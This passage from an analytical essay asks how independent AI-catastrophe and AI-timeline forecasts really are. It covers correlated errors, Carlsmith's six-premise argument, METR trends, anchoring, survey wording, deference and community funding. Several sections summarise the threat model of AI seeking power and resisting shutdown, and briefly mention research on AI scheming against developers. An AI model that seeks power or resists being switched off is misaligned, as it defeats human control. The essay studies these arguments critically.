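If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. The students were therefore right to pay attention to one another, and some of their extra confidence may have been justified. But outsiders are misled if they take the narrow range of final answers as a sign that the group is close to the truth.

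The students shared errors even before they saw anyone else's answers. On all six questions, the average of their first answers, taken on the logarithmic scale, was 12 to 55 percent too low. Keeping forecasters apart prevents copying but does not remove mistakes that people tend to make on their own.

Later research found that social influence can also improve a group's average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates if their first estimates included a few extremely high ones. A few absurd answers can badly distort an average, and discussion can moderate them or reduce their influence. When the first estimates were distributed more symmetrically, in a bell shape, giving some people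 more influence than others tended to make the group's average worse. The Zurich result therefore doesn't show that forecasters should never talk, because whether discussion improves a group's average depends on how its first estimates were distributed.

### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

People who combine probability forecasts sometimes extremize the average, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. There is a good argument for this when the forecasters hold different information, even though it can look like adding unjustified confidence.

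Suppose three engineers want to know whether a bridge needs repair, and half of all such bridges do. Each engineer runs a different test, and each result favours repair by odds of 7 to 3, so each engineer's estimate is 70 percent, and so is the average. But someone who had all three results, and knew that the tests don't tend to fail together, would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 percent. The average is lower because each engineer's estimate uses only one test, and averaging the estimates doesn't combine the evidence from all three.

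If instead the three engineers have all read the same test report, 70 percent is the right answer. Moving it to 93 percent would count one test three times. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier studies that reached the same conclusion in general form. Averaging more forecasters' judgments separates true statements from false ones better and better if the judgments are independent once we take the true answer into account, but not if the forecasters all have the same underlying probability in mind and differ only by random noise. In most real groups, people share some of their evidence but not all of it, and the right adjustment would count the shared part once.

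For rare events, extremizing can also move an average in the wrong direction. Suppose that only 5 percent of bridges need repair, and that each engineer's own test raises the probability to 10 percent. Together, three independent tests imply a probability of about 33 percent. But the usual method moves any average below 50 percent towards 0, so it would lower the engineers' average of 10 percent when it should raise it. The adjustment should instead move the average away from the probability everyone accepted before looking at their own evidence, which here is 5 percent. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe also disagree about that initial probability, so even if their evidence were independent, it would be unclear whether an average of 10 percent should go up or down.

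### How correlated are the errors of experts and AI systems?

In his panels of human experts, Cooke recorded where the true answer to each question fell in each expert's stated range of possibilities. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. By the formula above, a panel of ten with this correlation has an effective number of 2.2. The conversion is rough because the correlation isn't between errors measured in the original units.

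The correlation can be considerably higher among AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus 1 if the event had happened, or the probability itself if it had not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Because the models answered in 2025 about events since 2019, they had probably seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Removing the 27 percent of questions where this seemed likely left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

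With a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives an effective number of 1.18 for three models. Spiro's figure is about 1.3, which is 1/r, the upper limit for any number of such models.

Part of this correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, just as chance variation in the measured climate can make the errors of climate models correlate even when the models share no flaws. If two perfect forecasters both say 50 percent about every toss of a fair coin, their errors will have a correlation of 1. The 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models share mistakes that better reasoning could have avoided. Spiro contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from questions that involve a similar amount of chance.

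The correlation also doesn't show that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. A correlation measures how errors vary around their averages, so an overestimate that is the same on every question doesn't affect it. Averaging the three models' estimates doesn't remove this shared error.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' mistakes. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the Metaculus crowd had moved towards the models' answers. It had, but it had also moved towards the true outcomes, which explained most of the shift. After accounting for that, the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between a model-based forecast and the crowd's earlier one, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to 0.7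 points. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it's weak evidence that no copying took place. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than these models, which gives them little reason to copy.

The models may instead have picked up human errors from their training text. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's estimates tended to be too high on the same kinds of question as the models' estimates, especially questions about technology. Spiro had only five categories of question to compare, though, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

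A larger panel gave a broadly similar result on a very different task. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models from ten families to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. They compared the meanings of more than 7,000 answers and used the similarities to calculate an effective number of distinct answers. The panel averaged 1.69, compared with 1.43 when one model was asked repeatedly, so the other fifteen models added very little variety.

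These cases have no single correct interpretation, so the 1.69 measures similarity of content rather than shared error. It therefore isn't comparable with the effective numbers above. All 16 models had the same detailed instructions about structure and length, which may have made their answers more alike. The two studies cover particular tasks, and at least two of Spiro's three models are now old, though newer models may not be more independent. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

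### From dates to a catastrophe that happens once or never

The model of common and private errors fits questions with a numerical answer that somebody will eventually know, such as the year an AI system passes an exam. Even for these questions, it simplifies by giving every pair of forecasters the same correlation, whereas real forecasters come in groups. It also assumes that the errors have a stable variance. But when Cooke averaged the percentage errors of more and more panel forecasts, the average kept growing instead of settling, because enormous errors kept appearing.

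It isn't clear what the true value of p(doom) would be. Someone who says 10 percent and someone who says 90 percent both allow for either outcome, so whether or not AI causes a catastrophe, we won't learn what the right probability was in 2026. We could define the right probability as what a perfect reasoner would conclude from all the evidence available today, but nobody can look that up, and people disagree about whether the evidence supports a single number.

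Probabilities also have limits that dates don't, so a common error can't add ten percentage points to every estimate if one is already 95 percent. It makes more sense to think of a common error as multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. A factor of 3 would turn 1 percent into about 3 percent and 50 percent into 75 percent. The forecasters would still disagree widely, and the ratios between their odds would be the same as before.

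The formulas therefore apply to p(doom) only by analogy, and saying that a hundred p(doom) estimates carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones would be false precision.

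## Which arguments, models and earlier numbers do AI risk estimates have in common?

If many forecasters rely on the same argument, trend or questionnaire, a mistake in it will affect all their estimates. Nobody can calculate how strongly the errors in p(doom) estimates are correlated, but we can check which inputs the estimates share.

### The argument that AI will seek power

Much of the concern about AI catastrophe rests on one argument. A system that makes plans can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more money, computers and influence, and if nobody can switch it off. If developers build systems that are better at strategy than people, and those systems end up with goals that people don't share, the systems will have a reason to take power from people and to resist attempts to take it back.

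Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided this argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Multiplying the six gives the probability that the whole chain happens by 2070. He wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and presented the argument as his version of a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and others had already expressed.

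The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the argument and give their own probabilities. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's views as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
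|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a power-seeking version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
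| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters considered the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate is lower only because of the last three, especially the fifth, where their figure is an eighth of his. The sixth premise, that such a loss of power would be a catastrophe, is hardly a forecast, since Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics.

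The superforecasters put the probability of the whole chain at 1 percent, about five times the product of their separate figures. This may be partly because each figure is a median, and multiplying six medians doesn't necessarily give the median of each forecaster's product. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent.

Other people have reused Carlsmith's six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines claims that closely follow them and includes a table matching the two sets. One XPT participant recalled that about an eighth of the people in their group had copied Carlsmith's method and put in their own numbers.

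If the argument is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong too. Carlsmith names several ways it could be wrong. Most useful work may not require planning or an understanding of power, and collections of specialised systems could do it instead. Developers may also be able to remove most of the dangerous tendencies by training systems against any power-seeking that people can observe. He says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

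The chain can also give too low a figure, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for these cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to do harm.

### New numbers in the same argument

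Carlsmith tested how much his result depended on the six probabilities. With low values for all of them he got about 1 percent, and with high values about 40 percent. This range reflects uncertainty about the probabilities but not about the structure of the argument, which he kept fixed, as in a perturbed-parameter ensemble of climate models. The superforecasters' figures likewise show how the result changes if Carlsmith chose the wrong numbers, but they can't show whether his argument has the right form.

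Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The three-premise version is closer to a rewording of the first model than to a second model.

Evidence that doesn't depend on Carlsmith's six premises would be a more useful check on his argument. Carlsmith mentions that investors and academic economists don't seem to expect AI to produce explosive economic growth soon, and says this has made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. Neither group was estimating the risk of catastrophe, so their views can't replace the premises. But their views are evidence about how powerful AI will become, and a mistake in Carlsmith's argument wouldn't affect them.

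Some people estimate AI risk without using the power-seeking argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least about these ideas are the least concerned. Large surveys of AI researchers therefore probably include many people who have never examined the argument. This makes the argument less of a shared input, although people who lack the same information can also make the same mistakes.

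The link between familiarity and concern could mean that the argument persuades people, or that worried people seek it out. The Harvard event on AI risk gives some support to the first explanation. It centred on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs.

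By contrast, none of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some people may have answered as they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the presentation moved many newcomers' estimates in the same direction within one event. If it was misleading, they now share an error they didn't have before.

### Are the premises correlated?

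Multiplying the premises' probabilities is mathematically sound even if the premises are correlated, provided that each probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. People may find it hard to estimate probabilities this way.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of four safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who considers the safeguards one at a time will give each a 50 percent chance of failing and multiply these to get about a 6 percent chance that all four fail. The correct answer is about 33 percent, because if the first safeguard fails, AI is probably hard to control, and the others will probably fail too.

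Yudkowsky has warned about this kind of error under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent can't get more than about 53 percent when multiplying six of them, however strong the evidence. Both problems would lower the estimates of everyone who uses the method.

Carlsmith acknowledges these dangers but replies that an argument with only one or two premises has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many separate things must happen before a catastrophe. Correlations can also lower the risk, since an early, limited disaster could lead governments to restrict AI, which would make later disasters less likely. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

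In an online debate about a survey that used Carlsmith's premises, the survey's analyst compared two ways of combining the answers. Multiplying different people's answers, such as Alice's probability for the first premise and Bob's for the second, gave an average of about 9.6 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers gave an average of about 17.3 percent. The gap suggests that people who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others. The analyst thought the gap was tolerable when the estimates already differed by factors of ten or more, but accepted that this correlation was the strongest objection to mixing different people's answers.

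However, people's answers can be correlated even if the events are not. Someone may give high probabilities throughout because they are pessimistic by temperament, or because they have noticed a real common cause, such as AI becoming far more powerful than most people expect. Mixing the answers would remove some of the bias in the first case but throw away information in the second. We can't tell which case applies from the survey answers alone.

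### Models of when advanced AI will arrive

Any estimate of catastrophe by a certain date depends on when AI will be powerful enough to cause one. Timing has a modest direct effect on Carlsmith's estimate, because his deadline of 2070 was almost fifty years away. His first premise, that it will be feasible to build such AI by then, has a probability of 65 percent. Raising that to 100 percent would raise his total from about 5 to 8 percent. A mistake about timing matters much more for estimates that cover ten years or less, such as Hubinger's.

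Carlsmith based his 65 percent on expert opinion, his own views and recent research at Open Philanthropy. The best-known forecast from that research is Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors", which Open Philanthropy shared in 2020. Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution to estimate roughly how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

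Any forecast that relied on Cotra's report also relied on the idea that the brain is a useful guide to how much computation AI needs. If that comparison is misleading, collecting more forecasts based on it would not have revealed the problem.

Forecasters now often use a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each AI model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

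Several organisations have since published doubling times of about four months. The three figures below are all readings of the trend that METR measured, so they are not independent confirmation. The UK AI Security Institute got 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who forecast AI progress, used 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives "roughly every four months" and suggests that, if the trend continues, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks.

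Some mistakes in the trend would barely change forecasts based on it. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. With a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent reduction delays a forecast by little more than a month.

The choice of doubling time matters much more. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a full working month (about 167 hours) requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about 10 months at the faster of METR's two rates and about 22 months at the slower one. If success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to success at messier work, forecasts of when AI can do that work will be wrong at either rate.

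METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The best models had already reached that level, so none of the forecasters who use the trend can rely on its most recent measurements. They must either extrapolate from older ones or use another source.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

People who have just seen a number often give an answer close to it, even when it should have little influence on them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The XPT's organisers gave participants background material that included earlier estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum counted seven figures in the tournament report's copy of this material. Four were 5 percent, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 percent. The commenter suspected this list had helped keep the AI experts' answers close to 5 percent.

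The list does show that the participants had a common input. It also makes the 5 percent figure look better supported than it may have been, because the sources of the four figures could have influenced one another. The figures also didn't all describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5 percent, for example, was for an existential catastrophe by 2070, while the tournament asked about human extinction by 2100, so participants would have needed to adjust his number before using it.

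But the list can't show that anyone was anchored. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent in the same tournament. The commenter thought superforecasters might be better at resisting anchors. That is possible but hard to test, because almost any result fits if answers near 5 percent count as anchoring and answers far from it count as resistance. The experts may also have agreed with the earlier estimates because they found the reasoning convincing.

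An anchor can also keep estimates down. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22 percent, thought others had treated Ord's estimate of 10 percent and Carlsmith's similar one as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go higher. This is one person's impression, but the same list could have raised some estimates and lowered others. To measure the effect, the organisers would have had to withhold the list from a random subset of participants.

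### The questions themselves

People who answer the same question also have its wording in common. AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants.

One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. The surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

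The gap may come partly from differences other than the words "task" and "occupation". Before the question about all occupations, researchers considered four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences caused the gap.

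Another comparison kept the definition the same but varied the question format. Some researchers gave the year by which machines would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of doing every task. Others gave the probability that machines would do so within a certain number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The survey weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. If both bias answers in the same direction, averaging them won't remove the bias.

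More participants don't help either. The 2023 survey had about four times as many as the 2022 survey, which narrowed the margin of error around the average forecast, but Grace and colleagues point out that the individual forecasts had not moved closer together. The narrower margin only means that we know researchers' average answer to these particular questions more precisely.

Wording affects estimates of risk as well. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Other studies, including Kauk's experiment and the Harvard survey, have used AI Impacts' extinction question. Sharing a question makes answers easier to compare, but any bias in it will appear in all the studies.

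A Forecasting Research Institute study of the general public found a far larger effect. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. People who forecast regularly may be less sensitive to such changes.

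In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised a LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The question had no option below the slow scenario, in which AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was already a great deal of progress, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead people to expect more.

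One of the LEAP researchers replied that participants chose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" included anything slower. Some participants had made the opposite objection, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher also argued that a complete set of scenarios would make the survey too long, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. These points are reasonable, but they don't show how much the three descriptions influenced the answers. Measuring that would require giving some of the panel a different set of descriptions.

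The critic also noticed an error in how the institute reported the forecasts. Participants had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the average answers as probabilities, giving a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A predicted share of votes isn't the probability of winning, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. By December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

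The institute made this mistake when it described the results, so the experts may have understood the question correctly. But everyone who quoted the 23 percent as a probability before the correction repeated the mistake, including people with no connection to the panel.

### When forecasters should share evidence

Forecasters who read the same good evidence should agree more, and it would be foolish to ignore METR's measurements just to make an estimate more independent. The power-seeking argument may be popular because it is good. Carlsmith thinks much of the disagreement with superforecasters is about how much weight to give each consideration, and less of it is about which considerations matter. People who share all of their arguments can still weigh them independently.

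As with climate models, independence between forecasts matters most where observations leave room for doubt. METR's results for short tasks are measurements, so forecasters have good reason to all use them. It is an open question whether the trend will continue to tasks that take months, and whether AI that can do such tasks would seek power. If ten forecasters extend the trend for the same reason, their agreement adds little to that reason. It adds more if they reached the same conclusion through different reasoning, which depends partly on whether they had already heard one another's answers.

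## Who learns from whom among the people who make the estimates?

Geoffrey Hinton has given two estimates of the risk from AI. In 2024 he put the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he didn't usually give this figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that the opinions of everyone he knew suggested something like 10 to 20 percent. The lower figure has circulated widely, though Hinton called it "just a wild guess" when TechSpot reported it.

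Hinton's figure above 50 percent is his independent impression, the estimate he would give without deferring to anyone. To defer is to adopt another person's estimate, wholly or partly, because one trusts that person. Hinton arrives at his lower figure by deferring a good deal to others.

Deferring often makes sense for the person who does it. Suppose a hundred forecasters have equally accurate independent impressions with unrelated errors, and each moves halfway towards the estimate of one well-known researcher, who is no more accurate than they are. Each forecaster becomes more accurate, because averaging two independent estimates halves the variance of the error. But all hundred estimates now contain half of the researcher's error, so their average is only as reliable as that of about 4 independent impressions instead of 100. The spread of the estimates also halves, which makes the group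 look more certain than before.

If the forecasters move only a tenth of the way towards the researcher's estimate, their average is worth about 55 independent impressions. To know how much deference matters, we need to know both whom people trust and how much weight they give them.

### Whom forum users trust

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the most direct evidence. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk, ranked the three people they deferred to most about when advanced AI will arrive, and they could include themselves.

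"Myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Weighting first choices more than third choices hardly changed the results.

Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They therefore also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report as one group. A respondent who named all three people may have relied mostly on one set of ideas.

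Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who forecasts AI. The survey also had no question about how much weight people gave to each name. The distinction between deferring and judging for oneself is vague, because nobody has settled how closely someone must examine an argument before its conclusion counts as their own.

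Some respondents may have preferred to claim a view of their own. Clarke was surprised by how many did, and suspected that people who claim their own views had more reason to take part because "it's cool to say you have inside views". One reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often defer to Cotra or the other leading figures, in which case the answers understate the amount of deference.

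The survey was about dates, and there is less evidence about deference on the risk itself. A critic pointed to a post in which Yudkowsky suggested that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The post contained few substantial arguments but had a large impact, which the critic took as a sign of how strongly people defer to Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence, because a dramatic post by a famous author can attract attention without changing anyone's estimate.

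### Deference since the survey

Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. She thinks they understand the main arguments as well as she does and have much more practical experience with the most capable AI systems. Someone who still defers to Cotra may therefore be relying on METR's staff without knowing it. If the same person also extrapolates METR's trend, METR influences their forecast twice.

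Some forecasters try to avoid starting a chain in which people copy numbers that others have already copied. One who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore usually states estimates close to his independent impression. Taking other people's views into account would make his forecast slightly later and less certain. But he finds it hard to separate his own view from theirs, because it comes partly from talking to many different people. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, another forecaster is uneasy about giving probabilities at all, partly because of the same concern about copying.

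In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI taking power from people, but McLean found more opposition to standard views than expected. Experts in the field evidently don't all repeat one another. All the experts received the request not to defer, so the interviews can't show how much it changed their answers.

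### How the community trains and funds its members

People who learned a subject in the same places can also share an error without deferring to anyone. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In a summary of the research, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

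Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path. A computer science student joins a student group, reads about superintelligence, follows the debates on online forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. If this person later estimates the probability of catastrophe, many of the ideas behind the estimate will have come from one set of websites and organisations.

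This account shows how ideas could spread, but it concentrates on one community. Economists also tend to have similar training and read the same journals, so we can't tell from this account whether AI safety is unusually closed.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that the AI safety field is insular. It says the field built its own institutions because universities and academic journals were too slow. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or share papers before outside experts have reviewed them. In Berkeley and San Francisco, colleagues are often also close friends or partners. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

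Close contact saves time, and the article acknowledges that the forums host detailed, good-faith discussion. But researchers who mostly hear from people who share their assumptions have fewer chances to discover that one is wrong. Transformer cites a paper that raises this concern about research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly work against their developers. Most of the claims come from a small set of overlapping authors who already thought that very powerful AI could arrive soon. Forecasters who cite several of these papers may have fewer independent sources than they think.

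The field's funding is also concentrated. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Carlsmith's argument and Cotra's model both came out of Open Philanthropy, and METR has hired some of its former staff.

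A funder can make views more alike without telling anyone what to conclude. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to apply for money to reduce it, and a funder that takes the risk seriously has little reason to support them. People paid to study AI risk will therefore be more worried about it than average, even if each reached their view alone.

Governments have made the field less dependent on a few donors. One public tally covers about $764 million in grants and government programmes up to mid-2026. Open Philanthropy provided 23 percent of that sum and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, 19 percent. Governments account for 44 percent, almost all of it since 2023, and Britain is the largest government funder. Some of the government figures are budgets for several years rather than money already spent. The tally also understates Open Philanthropy's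 share, because it lists $177 million in individual grants, while Open Philanthropy's annual totals come to about $305 million.

New funders don't necessarily bring new views, because they may hire from the existing community. For example, Christiano, who was among those forum users said they trusted most, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

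A dispute in 2026 showed how a closed group can appear to confirm its own opinions. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They also wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power.

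One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, recommended essays by some of the most central invitees, and then reported the survey results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Even if the essays changed nobody's mind, people who think advanced AI is far away or harmless are unlikely to attend such a summit. The median is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

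### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased algorithms. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences and classified authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that, among authors with more than one paper, 83.1 percent of the ties between co-authors were within safety or within ethics.

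Some of this separation follows from the method. A safety paper counts toward the "safety" label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to have the same label. The 83 percent figure also overstates how separate the two groups are, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few very well-connected people connect much of the network, but this has little to do with the divide between safety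 and ethics.

Another of their results is better evidence of a real divide. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random.

Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities can be hostile. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Aaronson said he had recently thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

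People who rarely work together can still have similar concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found different main themes but substantial overlap in concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Co-authorship therefore doesn't fully show which ideas people have encountered.

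### Ties between people don't measure their errors

Social ties make it easier for people to share an error, but none of these studies tests whether they do. Clarke and McCaffary didn't check whether Cotra's followers made the same mistakes she did, and Roytburg and Miller didn't examine forecasts at all. To find out, researchers would need to use questions with known answers and test whether people who defer to one another, or who work together, make more highly correlated errors than strangers do.

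Colleagues may pass on a mistake, but they may also notice and correct it. A group of strangers can also be wrong, as the students in Zurich were.

### People who came to the question from elsewhere

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines could come to dominate people as they became more capable. Wiener wrote before the community's forums existed, so he formed his view independently of them, though today's researchers may have taken the idea from him.

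Large surveys also sample people well outside the forums. AI Impacts recruits researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and most of them probably did not take their estimates from Cotra or Yudkowsky. In the survey of 111 AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the community's standard term for the idea that power would be useful to an AI system for almost any goal.

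People can know an idea without knowing its technical name, and AI risk has been in the news since 2023. Familiarity and concern tend to go together, so many of the researchers who gave high estimates may have encountered the community's arguments, while those who gave low ones may not have. We can't tell how independent the estimates are without knowing where each researcher first heard the arguments.

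Hinton is probably the best-known person to become worried late and by a separate route. He had worked on neural networks for decades before leaving Google in 2023, partly to speak more freely about the dangers. That May, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". Because he knows the technology extremely well and built his career outside the AI safety community, his concern counts for more than another forum user's.

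But the reason Hinton gives is the core of the familiar power-seeking argument. MIT Sloan reports that he worries an AI system able to set its own subgoals will quickly realise that gaining control helps it achieve its other goals. His agreement is evidence that the argument can persuade an expert from outside the community, but if the argument is wrong, his estimate is wrong for the same reason as the community's.

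## If forecasters share so much, why do they disagree so widely?

AI risk forecasters share arguments, trends, questionnaires and social circles, yet some of their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. One might object that people who disagree that much can't share the assumptions that matter most. If one forecaster says 20 percent and another says 0.1 percent, the second must doubt something that the first believes, so a mistake that invalidates one estimate may not affect the other.

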